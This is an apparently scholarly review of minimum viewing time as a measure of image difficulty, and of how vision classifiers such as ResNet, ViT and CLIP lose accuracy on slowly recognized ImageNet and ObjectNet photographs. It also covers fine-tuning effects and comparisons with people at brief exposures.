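Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible for networks, and asked which was easier for a network. People were right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This suggests that people and networks find some of the same things hard, but the pairs came from the two extremes, so the result is weak evidence about the images in between. The task also required a conscious judgment of difficulty, which a viewing-time experiment does not.

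In a second experiment, eight people described 300 of the images. The networks' average accuracy was 61% on images with a normal presentation and 34% on those with a very odd one. It was 64% when the image had a clear main object and 37% when it had none. The lack of a clear main object would matter much less for viewing times, because Mayo and colleagues cropped each photograph around one object. For example, every network might misclassify a photograph of a cluttered desk because the official label is "computer mouse" and the networks label the image "keyboard", yet people could recognize the cropped mouse in 50 ms.

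More recent work also finds a gap between difficulty for models and difficulty for people. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, measured how similarly a large set of vision models represent each image. The models agreed more on images that were typical of their class or that networks tended to label alike. The models' agreement had no significant relationship with how recognizable, nameable or memorable the images were for people. These measures don't include viewing time, but the result makes it risky to use agreement between models as a substitute for testing people.

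Huang and colleagues' results seem at first to show the opposite. They tested models on 12,000 sets of three generated pictures, one easy, one medium and one hard. A model's responses to a set fit a human-like order if it never gets a harder picture right while missing an easier one. Most models fitted this order for more than 85% of the sets.

However, a model can reach that figure just by being less accurate on harder pictures. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy pictures, 80% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones, and its errors within a set are independent. Its responses would fit the order 86% of the time: 38% with all three right, 38% with only the easy and medium ones right, 9.5% with only the easy one right and 0.5% with none right. The result is therefore good evidence that accuracy falls as a language model's descriptions get harder, but weak evidence that models and people agree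 about individual images.

### Pose, lighting and other visible causes

Viewing times would be more useful if developers knew which visible features made an image slow to recognize. Mayo and colleagues looked for such features in the *ImageNet-X* labels (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022). To create these labels, a trained annotator compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, lighting or an object in the way, made it different. Software then used the annotator's written description to pick the main factor.

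These labels help explain models' mistakes. For one network with 84% accuracy, differences in texture, subcategory (such as a dog's breed) and occlusion were each about twice as common among its mistakes as among all images. But Mayo and colleagues found no clear relationship between the labels and viewing times. The table gives some of their results for ImageNet photographs. The last column gives numbers of photographs, calculated from the published percentages.

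| Main factor | Share of the 17 ms group | Share of the 10-second group | Photographs in all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 20.7% | 27.3% | 405 |
| Pattern | 27.6% | 19.4% | 353 |
| Pose | 21.4% | 22.7% | 336 |
| Colour | 22.8% | 16.9% | 290 |
| Smaller object | 0% | 4.1% | 57 |
| Partial view | 0.7% | 2.1% | 24 |
| Darker | 0.7% | 1.2% | 7 |
| Blocked by an object or person | 0% | 0% | 3 |

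Pose was the main factor about equally often in the fastest and slowest groups. This is fair evidence that an unusual pose alone does not make an image slow to recognize, though the labels do not record how unusual the pose is. A cup turned slightly to the left and a cup seen from below would get the same label.

The table has too few examples to show whether occlusion or darkness matters. Occlusion was the main factor in only 3 of the 1,564 photographs, and darkness in only 7. The object in a photograph can be partly blocked even when the main factor is "background". Annotators chose the labels by comparing each photograph with images that a ResNet-50 was most confident about, which may be why the labels fit models' mistakes better than people's viewing times.

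Mayo and colleagues describe the slow images more loosely. They found that quick images tend to be typical of their class, while slow ones are atypical in many ways, with more occlusion, difficult lighting and sometimes blur. This is plausible and fits the finding that networks do badly on oddly presented objects. But the researchers had already sorted the images by viewing time, which makes it easy to see any slow image as atypical. A better test would be to have one group of people rate how typical each photograph is, then check whether the ratings predict another group's viewing times.

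### Which explanations the experiment rules out

The experiment deals best with wrong labels. If a photograph of a vase is labeled "lampshade", most people will still choose "vase" after 10 seconds, so the photograph fails at every exposure and never gets a minimum viewing time. Wrong labels that the researchers failed to remove can still raise the difficulty score.

Unfamiliar names are also unlikely to explain most slow images. The objects are common, and people read the list beforehand and had unlimited time to choose. If many people did not know what a "cleaver" was, they would do badly on all the cleavers, even after viewing them for 10 seconds. Unfamiliar names could therefore distort comparisons between classes, but they would not explain why one cleaver takes longer to recognize than another.

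Ambiguity is harder to rule out. The list contains both "pill bottle" and "water bottle", and someone who glimpses an image may see a bottle but not which kind. In such cases, the viewing time measures how long people need to choose between two names rather than to see that the object is a bottle.

Inattention should affect quickly and slowly recognized images alike, because the program assigned photographs and exposures at random. Inattention can make the measured recognition speed of an individual photograph inaccurate, but it cannot explain broad differences between large groups of images.

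Low resolution could still be a cause of slow recognition. An object that fills only 50 by 50 pixels of the original photograph becomes blurred when software enlarges it to 224 by 224. The table above contains slight evidence of this effect, since none of the 145 photographs in the 17 ms group had "smaller object" as the main factor. If size made no difference, about five would be expected, and the chance of finding none would then be below 1%. But with 16 factors, one such pattern is not very surprising. Anyone with the original photographs could test this properly by comparing each object's box size with its viewing time. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), which tested time limits for people who label images, also includes small subjects among those that might need longer viewing.

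Unlike these other explanations, occlusion is a real source of visual difficulty, not a flaw in the measurement. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people judged whether pictures matched, and their accuracy and reaction times differed between original and object-occluded pictures. The viewing-time experiment did not remove occlusion or vary it separately. Its images probably contain less occlusion than everyday scenes, since the researchers chose ObjectNet photographs in which the object was clear.

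Visual complexity alone poorly explains why some images take longer to recognize. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) gives the example of a picture packed with carrots, which a complexity measure may rate as highly complex even though it is easy to understand. The paper's method predicts how long people take to understand a scene, and how many eye movements they make, better than complexity measures do.

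### Slow to see or slow to work out

Even a perfectly measured viewing time would not show whether the eye needs longer to take in a slow image or the brain needs longer to interpret it.

Brain recordings might distinguish these cases. Gordon reports that Mayo and Cummings were investigating whether hard images use brain areas not normally used for vision. The brain-imaging analysis in Cummings's thesis was only a first step toward finding a neural signature of difficulty, so this work is not yet evidence that slow images need a different kind of processing.

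Reaction times provide some evidence that speed and difficulty are separate. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) defines difficulty as how much people disagree about a picture's label, which had a correlation of 0.565 with their median reaction time. On 3,565 pictures that everyone labelled the same way, the time a model used still predicted people's reaction times, with a correlation of 0.213. Some pictures therefore take people longer even when nobody disagrees about the label. These people had no limit on viewing time, so the same may not hold for minimum viewing times.

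### Is minimum viewing time objective?

Mayo and colleagues call minimum viewing time the first objective measure of image difficulty, and describe it as absolute and independent of models. The last claim is correct, since no classifier takes part in the measurement. This independence is useful for building test sets, because a set of images chosen because one model fails on them will be unfairly hard for that model and may be easy for the next one.

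But the measure still depends on how the researchers ran the experiment:

- **The screen.** Slow home monitors probably made some photographs seem quicker than they are.
- **The mask.** Each photograph had its own scrambled mask, and some masks probably interrupted processing better than others. Two equally clear photographs could then have different viewing times.
- **The class list.** With more similar names on the list, the same photographs would have seemed slower.
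- **The people.** Someone who has never owned a space heater will probably need longer to recognize one. In the study of scene understanding, one person's response times had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the mean of the other 16 people.

The viewing time needed to recognize a photograph, such as 100 ms, depends on the experiment as well as the photograph. The order of the photographs from quickest to slowest may be more stable than the times. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a different mask, list and group of people, then comparing the two rankings.

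Jiang and colleagues ran a check of this kind for the c-score by comparing one network's rankings with those from three others of broadly similar design, and found correlations above 0.91. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the network, much as a mathematics student and a music student would disagree about which courses are hard. Viewing times measure difficulty for people directly, but there is less evidence that a second experiment would rank the same photographs in the same order.

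## Classifier accuracy on quickly and slowly recognized images

Mayo and colleagues ran more than fifty classifiers on the photographs they had graded. They gave the classifiers the same square crops and the same 50 possible classes that they had given people. All of the classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

The table gives the results for four of them. Quick images here have a minimum viewing time of 17 ms, and slow images are in the 10-second group. Each gap is the robustness gap in percentage points.

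| Model | Quick: ImageNet | Quick: ObjectNet | Quick: gap | Slow: ImageNet | Slow: ObjectNet | Slow: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 | 64.7% | 27.0% | 37.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 80.7% | 44.9% | 35.8 |
| SWSL-ResNeXt | 96.9% | 94.0% | 2.9 | 85.5% | 57.4% | 28.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 98.1% | 96.6% | 1.5 | 73.9% | 70.1% | 3.8 |

ViT-L/16 is a large vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. SWSL-ResNeXt is a relative of ResNet-50 that was first trained on a huge collection of hashtagged photographs. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a padlock", and selects the class whose text matches best. This is called zero-shot classification because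 CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

On quickly recognized images, three of the four models have almost no gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. On slowly recognized images, switching from ImageNet to ObjectNet lowers ViT-L/16's accuracy by about 36 points and SWSL-ResNeXt's by 28. Only CLIP does nearly as well on ObjectNet as on ImageNet for these slower images. Testing only on quickly recognized images would therefore wrongly suggest that ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds no longer matter.

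ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet falls with each slower group. From the fastest group to the slowest, its scores are 80.3%, 79.7%, 62.9%, 53.3%, 44.8% and 27.0%. On ImageNet, slowly recognized images make up about 15% of the graded photographs but about 40% of ResNet-50's errors on them, based on group sizes inferred from the published percentages.

The slow groups contain about 249 ImageNet and 345 ObjectNet photographs, so chance can move a slow-image gap by 7 or 8 points in either direction. CLIP's true gap could easily be zero. But its gap differs from ViT-L/16's by 32 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

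A harder problem is that the 10-second group includes every photograph people failed to recognize at 250 ms. Within this group, people might need an average of three seconds to recognize ObjectNet's photographs but only one second for ImageNet's. Part of each accuracy gap would then come from ObjectNet's photographs being harder, rather than from a model's trouble with unfamiliar ones. Comparing photographs with equal difficulty scores would reduce this problem.

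### How the gap changes as models grow

Developers usually release a network in several sizes, and larger versions tend to be more accurate. Mayo and colleagues asked whether larger versions are also more robust. They plotted each model as a point, with its gap on quick images on the horizontal axis and its gap on slow images on the vertical axis, and drew arrows from small versions to large ones. An arrow is flat if the larger version closes the gap only on quick images, and diagonal if it closes both gaps.

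The table gives the smallest and largest versions in each of four families. SimCLR trains a network on unlabelled photographs to recognize that two altered copies come from the same picture.

| Family | Gap on quick images | Gap on slow images | ObjectNet accuracy on slow images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 28.4 → 42.0 | 20.6% → 30.7% |
| ViT-T/16 to ViT-L/16 | 23.9 → 2.2 | 23.8 → 35.8 | 10.7% → 44.9% |
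| SimCLR, ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 27.4 → 15.2 | 37.2 → 35.2 | 17.4% → 28.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 6.7 → 1.5 | 15.0 → 3.8 | 33.6% → 70.1% |

In most families, as in the first three rows, the gap shrinks on quick images but stays the same or grows on slow ones. In the CLIP family, both gaps shrink. Mayo and colleagues call this a new scaling law and say its causes are unknown.

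Their claim that some families improve on easy images but not on hard ones is true of the gap but not of accuracy. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy on slow ObjectNet images rose by 10.1 points, slightly more than the 9.4 points on quick ones. The slow-image gap grew because accuracy on slow ImageNet images rose even more, from 49.0% to 72.7%. Someone who needs a classifier for difficult photographs would be better off with the larger network, despite its larger gap.

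More training data had much the same effect as a larger network. EfficientNet-S, a compact network, had a gap of 22.8 points on quick images and 41.6 on slow ones. A version also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than the standard ImageNet, had gaps of 2.9 and 41.1. Similarly, a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet's training photographs had a smaller quick-image gap than one trained on a fifth of them (14.1 points against 28.8), but a larger slow-image gap (37.7 against 25.3).

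As a control, Mayo and colleagues compared the gaps on two random subsets of photographs. Random subsets contain the same mix of quickly and slowly recognized images, so a model family that closes the gap on one should also close it on the other.

Small differences between models in the same family are weak evidence of a trend. As the SimCLR network grew, its slow-image gap fell from 37.2 to 32.0 points, then rose to 35.2. Mayo and colleagues describe this family as roughly flat in one place and mildly improving in another, and the data fit either description. They also suggest that the largest CLIP models were beginning to lose robustness again, but the slow-image gap rose by only 1.6 points between the two largest vision-transformer versions, a difference that chance could easily produce.

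### From slow images to overstated scores

These results are the core of an argument against current benchmarks. It has four premises:

1. Minimum viewing time orders images by difficulty.
2. Benchmarks contain few slow images.
3. Classifiers lose most accuracy on slow images.
4. Real use contains more slow images than benchmarks do.

If all four are true, benchmark scores overstate how well classifiers hold up in use.

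The ordering by difficulty is well supported for groups of images, but not for single photographs. The images were graded without using classifiers, so the steady fall in classifier accuracy from group to group is independent evidence that the groups differ in difficulty. Accuracy barely changes between the two fastest groups, however, and slow home monitors may have made those groups harder to separate. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds some informal support. It compared the ObjectNet photographs that a ResNet-152 labelled correctly with the most confidence to its most confident mistakes. In the six classes shown, the correctly labelled photographs also looked easy to people, and the mislabelled ones looked hard.

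The shortage of slow images is also real, at least in ImageNet and ObjectNet. How much it matters depends on simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of slow images in a benchmark, *q* a model's accuracy on quick images and *h* its accuracy on slow ones. Treating every image as either quick or slow, the reported score is

*A* = (1 − *s*)*q* + *sh*.

If people recognize 90% of a test set's images quickly and the rest slowly, a model that correctly classifies 95% of the quick images and 60% of the slow ones has an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Halving its error rate on the slow images, from 40% to 20%, raises overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

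In the experiment, for example, CLIP's largest version scored 86.9% on all the ObjectNet photographs and SWSL-ResNeXt scored 82.3%, a difference of less than five points. On the photographs that people recognized slowly, the difference was almost 13 points.

The best-supported premise is that classifiers lose the most accuracy on images that people recognize slowly, since accuracy fell on these images in every model family. SWSL-ResNeXt lost 11 points between quickly and slowly recognized ImageNet photographs, while ResNet-50 lost 30. On ObjectNet, the losses ranged from 27 points for the largest CLIP model to 53 for ResNet-50.

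The fourth premise has almost no direct evidence. If *r* is the share of slow images in real use, the benchmark overstates accuracy in use by

(*r* − *s*)(*q* − *h*).

For the model above, *q* − *h* is 35 points. If 30% of the images in real use are slow, compared with 10% in the benchmark, the model's real accuracy is 84.5% and the benchmark score is 7 points too high. The score is accurate on average if the two shares are equal, and too low if real use has a smaller share of slow images.

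Mayo and colleagues did not measure *r*, since even their COCO pilot used photographs from the web. Nobody graded frames from a security camera, a household robot or a car.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Quick labelling by consensus removes hard photographs from datasets, which suggests that they are more common in the world than in the datasets. *Contemplating real-world object classification* reports that many ObjectNet objects are recognizable only after careful examination, and ordinary people took those photographs at home. But ObjectNet's creators had asked them to photograph objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, which people don't normally do.

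Some applications probably involve fewer slow images than ImageNet. A person who photographs a lamp to search for it in an online shop stands in front of it, holds the phone steady and tries again if the picture is blurred. A robot tidying a dark bedroom has to use whatever view it gets, although it can move closer for a better one. So *r* must differ between applications, and no single figure could establish the premise for all of them. A developer could estimate *r* for one product by running the viewing-time test on a few hundred random frames from the product's camera.

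The conclusion about robustness should rest on the extra drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. ImageNet's slowly recognized photographs come from the same source as the networks' training photographs, so ResNet-50's 64.7% accuracy on them shows that they are difficult but doesn't show that the network fails under a distribution shift.

Without the fourth premise, we can still draw a weaker conclusion, that an average score on a mostly easy benchmark is poor evidence of accuracy on slow images. Cummings makes roughly this point in Gordon's article, saying that current evaluations don't show whether models recognize images that are hard for people. This is enough reason to report accuracy on slow images separately, but it doesn't establish how much too high any particular score is.

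### Whether fine-tuning explains CLIP's advantage

Mayo and colleagues used CLIP as it was but fine-tuned the other models, training them further on a new task with 90 passes through ImageNet photographs of the 50 classes. If this extra training made those models rely more on what is typical of ImageNet, the experiment would exaggerate CLIP's advantage.

The results for Noisy Student, a network trained partly on photographs that an earlier network had labelled, are a strong sign of such damage. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists its published ObjectNet accuracy as 68.5%, but after the fine-tuning it scored 51.2% on the experiment's ObjectNet photographs. Its accuracy should have risen, because the experiment used cropped objects and only 50 classes. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 version did rise, from 72.3% in the same list to 85.8% in the experiment.

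Noisy Student scored almost 9 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and had the largest slow-image gap of all the models, at 44.6 points. Part of the drop may come from image size, because its developers built it for images much larger than 224 pixels. But a result this odd is also a reason to doubt the figures for the other fine-tuned models.

The training settings make it plausible that fine-tuning damaged the networks. Mayo and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.1, which is typical for training from scratch but high for fine-tuning. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the network, and large steps can overwrite much of what it has already learned.

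According to the appendix, the fine-tuning data were parts of ImageNet's training and validation sets. The experiment's ImageNet photographs all come from the validation set. Training on those photographs would have inflated both the networks' ImageNet scores and their gaps. This probably did not happen, since a network can usually memorize a few thousand photographs in 90 passes, and ResNet-50 still missed over a third of the slowly recognized ones. The researchers may have used the validation photographs only to monitor training.

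Other work supports the concern that fitting a model to ImageNet makes it less robust. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot use shrank the robustness gap by up to 75% compared with standard ImageNet models, but that almost all of this benefit disappeared once CLIP had full supervision on ImageNet. The paper notes that CLIP's large and varied training data or its use of language could also matter. Zhai and colleagues likewise think CLIP's scores probably benefit from the lack of fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found a smaller effect. Fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than zero-shot ones but kept a significant advantage.

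Two newer image-text models, PEcore and Google's SigLIP 2, show the same effect. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), who built PEcore, tested both by zero-shot matching in *Perception Encoder*. *DINOv3* (2025) tested both by training a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each unchanged network.

| Model | Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| PEcore G | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 80.2% |
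| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 78.6% |

With a classifier trained on ImageNet, both models scored about 4 points higher on ImageNet and 8 or 9 points lower on ObjectNet than with text matching. If the trained classifier had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 names while text matching used only the 113 shared ones, the longer list would explain part of the drop on ObjectNet. The ImageNet scores also cover all 1,000 classes, so subtracting the columns does not give a true robustness gap. But a shift of 12 or 13 points between the two datasets is large compared with most of the differences researchers use to rank models.

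The objection does not explain everything, because Mayo and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-L/16 and SWSL-ResNeXt, and those networks had almost no gap on quickly recognized images. Fine-tuning would have to harm recognition of slowly recognized ObjectNet images while barely affecting recognition of the quick ones. That is possible, since a network may first lose its ability to handle unusual views, but nobody has tested it on these photographs.

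Researchers could test the models fairly by fine-tuning CLIP on the 50 classes with the same settings, or by skipping fine-tuning for the many networks that already had a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ignoring every class outside the 50. Until someone does this, the experiment supports the claim that zero-shot CLIP was more robust on slow images than fine-tuned ImageNet models, but it does not show that the way CLIP learned made the difference.

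The evidence suggests that vision-language models, which Mayo and colleagues' abstract describes as the most robust and human-like, owe their robustness more to their training data than to language. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions to ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs with labels. The two kinds were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP.

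By 2025, a model could match the leading image-text models on ObjectNet without learning from text. The model in *DINOv3* learned from images alone, without captions or labels, and reached 79.0% with a classifier trained on ImageNet. This is between the scores of two image-text models, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, under the same method. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 66.4%.

### What a gap in percentage points can hide

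A small robustness gap can come from high accuracy on ObjectNet or low accuracy on ImageNet, and CLIP's comes partly from each. On slowly recognized ImageNet photographs, its largest version scored 73.9%, about the same as ResNet-152 and well below SWSL-ResNeXt's 85.5%. If CLIP had matched SWSL-ResNeXt on these photographs, its gap would have been 15 points instead of 4.

Smaller versions of CLIP show the problem more clearly. One based on an enlarged ResNet-50 was right on 43.8% of the slowly recognized ImageNet photographs and 48.7% of the slowly recognized ObjectNet ones. It was wrong on more than half of the photographs in each group, but its gap was negative, which looks like perfect robustness.

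Larger models with more data nearly always score higher, so ranking by accuracy would mostly favor larger models. Mayo and colleagues therefore chose to compare models by the gap in accuracy between quickly and slowly recognized images, and they accept that a more robust model may be less accurate. This is reasonable for studying robustness, but a developer choosing a classifier would also want to know its accuracy. The largest CLIP is still more accurate than SWSL-ResNeXt on ObjectNet photographs that people recognize slowly, at 70.1% against 57.4%.

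Gaps in percentage points also shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. A model with 98.8% accuracy on quick ImageNet images and 96.6% on quick ObjectNet images has a gap of only 2.2 points, but its error rate is almost three times as high on the ObjectNet images. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. ResNet-50 has odds of 94.4 to 5.6, or about 16.9, on quick ImageNet images and about 4.1 on quick ObjectNet images. The ratio of the first to the second is also about 4.1, where 1 would mean no gap.

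| Model | Odds ratio on quick images | Odds ratio on slow images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| ViT-T/16 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| SWSL-ResNeXt | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Some of the earlier findings look different when the gaps are expressed as odds ratios. In percentage points, ResNet-50's gap was nearly three times as large on slow images as on quick ones, but the odds ratios, 5.0 and 4.1, differ much less. In the vision-transformer family, the gap on quick images fell from 23.9 points to 2.2 with the larger network. The odds ratio hardly changed, so the larger network was much more accurate on both datasets but not relatively better at ObjectNet.

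Other findings hold on both scales. Larger ResNets improve on quick images and get worse on slow ones, while CLIP improves on both. The quick-image ratios for the best models are rough because these models made so few errors. ViT-L/16 missed only two of about 160 ImageNet photographs and four of about 117 ObjectNet ones. Neither scale is the correct one, but a scaling law that holds for a model family on only one of them is weak evidence about how that family learns.

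### The human baseline on slow images

Mayo and colleagues report that people in the laboratory identified even the hardest images almost perfectly, and that people's accuracy hardly differs between ImageNet and ObjectNet. Both results follow partly from how the researchers sorted the photographs.

A photograph enters the 10-second group only if a majority of answers at 10 seconds are correct, so people score at least 57% on every image in the group at that exposure, while a classifier can score zero. The comparison also leaves out photographs that people could not recognize, on which the classifier might have been more accurate.

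The sorting also evens out people's accuracy between the datasets. If ObjectNet were much harder for people than ImageNet, more of its photographs would end up in the slower groups, but people would still do about equally well on both datasets within each group. The near-zero gap in people's accuracy within a group is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The similar difficulty scores of the two datasets as a whole are better evidence because they don't depend on the sorting.

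People and classifiers can each look more sensitive to small image changes when the test pictures are selected by their own failures. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an older experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until more than half of people failed to name the object. At that point, a tiny further reduction lowered accuracy by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision programs. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the programs lack. But when pictures were chosen using a network's breaking point instead, the network had a moderately high drop in accuracy and people had a low one.

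The laboratory results partly resolve the objection for slow images. The twelve people tested in the laboratory had not taken part in the grading, so their accuracy does not depend on luck in the original seven answers. However, the researchers had already removed the unrecognizable photographs, and the sample was small. If the laboratory photographs were typical, only about 25 of them were slow images.

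Selection by people is also less of a problem when comparing classifiers with each other, since it does not obviously favour one network over another. The difference between CLIP and ViT-L/16 on slow images can be measured without a human baseline. For a fairer comparison with people, researchers could report the accuracy of both people and models on all the photographs whose labels experts had checked, including those that most online workers missed.

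### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for models from 2025 or 2026 on the viewing-time groups. The photographs, grades and human answers are public, so testing these models would need no new participants.

Overall scores on ObjectNet have risen a great deal. On whole, uncropped photographs from the classes shared with ImageNet, PEcore scored 88.2% and SigLIP 2 scored 88.0%. When the models had to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes, they scored 79.0% and 78.1%. These results are more impressive without cropping, because *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that isolating the object raised earlier networks' accuracy by about 20–30%, and even then left a gap of at least 15% from ImageNet.

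Larger PEcore models also improve in a way that resembles what Mayo and colleagues found for CLIP. From the smallest version to the largest, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.4% to 85.4%, while ObjectNet accuracy rose from 71.9% to 88.2%. Bolya and colleagues credit changes in training as well as size. One change was to train the network on heavily cropped, flipped, brightened and darkened copies of pictures, which raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Mayo and colleagues report that partial views and poor light are also common in slowly recognized images, so this training may help with those images too.

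But average accuracy doesn't show how well these models do on images that people recognize slowly. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are slow. A model with 88.2% accuracy overall could be right on every quick image and only 41% of the slow ones, or equally accurate on both. Accuracy has improved so much since 2019 that old figures such as ResNet-50's 27% are a poor guide to current models, but this improvement doesn't show that the weakness on slow images is gone.

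Progress on ObjectNet does not guarantee robustness to other changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, such as new collections of photographs, but not on digital corruptions.

The 2025 test by Huang and colleagues used generated pictures and older types of network. The closest evidence for chat models that accept images comes from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), which compared people's descriptions of scenes with those of models from 2017 to 2025. Models from before the chat era did about as well as the lowest-ranked people on ordinary COCO photographs, but significantly worse than them on film scenes that took more common sense to understand. The newer chat models came close to the highest-ranked people on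 both sets.

The older models' weakness was much easier to see on the harder pictures, as the argument from slow images would predict. The newer models had largely overcome it. However, the scenes were hard because of what was happening in them, not because they contained objects that take long to recognize. Another limitation is that two language models graded the descriptions. The film scenes were also online, so the chat models might have seen them in training, and the researchers added a test on 100 pictures that nobody had posted. A rerun of the viewing-time groups would need a similar check, because ImageNet's photographs have been online for years.

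## How long the people in a comparison may look

A classifier has human-level accuracy if it scores as well as people do on the same images, and people's scores depend on how long they can look. Suppose people correctly identify 80% of photographs after seeing them for 50 ms and 90% after 200 ms. A network with 85% accuracy would score higher than people who had 50 ms but lower than people who had 200 ms. Kul and Wills compared each of their six networks with people's scores at both of these exposures, but many comparisons use a single brief exposure.

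### Comparisons at one brief exposure

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) gave eight people and three networks the same blurred and noisy photographs. The people saw each photograph for 100 ms, then a small cross for half a second, and then picked the photograph's class from eight names, such as elephant and llama. Dodge and Karam chose 100 ms because it leaves no time for eye movements, so people have to rely on their overall impression of the picture.

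Dodge and Karam fine-tuned the three networks, already trained on ImageNet, on clean photographs of the eight classes. People and networks then did about equally well on clean test photographs, but people did far better on distorted ones. Networks fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and distorted photographs did almost as well as people at most levels of distortion, though people were still ahead at the heaviest levels.

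The procedure probably helped people at the lighter levels. Dodge and Karam first showed each photograph at its heaviest distortion. If the viewer named it correctly, they counted all the lighter levels as correct too. If not, the viewer saw it again later with less distortion. Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time at the heaviest level, but would have a 33% chance of credit by the third attempt. The networks followed the same procedure, but those trained only on clean photographs tended to give every heavily distorted picture the same label, so their extra attempts often repeated the same wrong answer. People's lead at the heaviest level is the most reliable part of the result, because everyone had only one attempt there.

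The experiment also had no backward mask. If this is equivalent to about 100 ms of extra exposure, the participants received roughly as much visual input as they would have from a masked exposure of 200 ms.

In the best-known comparison, the model-vs-human benchmark, people saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a noise mask. They then chose from 16 categories, such as "chair" and "dog". Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory room and collected 85,120 answers. They converted the answers of 52 models to the same categories. The benchmark used 17 sets of altered images. Five consisted of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve contained photographs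 with changes such as added noise, blur, lower contrast or rotation.

Researchers limited the exposure to 200 ms to reduce recurrent processing in people, because most of the models were feedforward networks. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* gives another reason for choosing 200 ms. A person can't begin an eye movement in response to the picture in that time, so a researcher can give the model a single image as its input.

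The table shows the average accuracy of some of the models over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt | 940 million | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

Noisy Student beat the human average by a large margin, ViT-L also beat it, and CLIP came close. The best models did better than people on twelve of the sets, but people did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. More training data improved accuracy more than any change in the networks' design.

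Geirhos and colleagues describe these models as exceeding "human feedforward performance", but acknowledge that people might score higher with more time. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) reports that the same group's experiments with adults limited answering time as well as viewing time, requiring an answer within 1.5 seconds after the picture disappeared.

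The exposure time also influenced which images the benchmark included. Geirhos and colleagues left out distortion levels at which people's accuracy averaged below 20%, because people were then close to guessing. With a longer exposure, people might have passed 20% at some of those levels, and the benchmark would then include harder images.

### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured people's accuracy at several exposure times. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, with no background, each upright and in 180 random rotations. The test used 147 of these pictures, 51 upright and 96 rotated.

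Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and another twelve saw it for 150 ms. A flickering chequerboard then masked the picture for half a second, and two names appeared, one of them correct. Each person saw 49 pictures and never saw the same object in two poses. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

The researchers gave the same two-way choice to five networks trained only for vision and to seven vision-language models.

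| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
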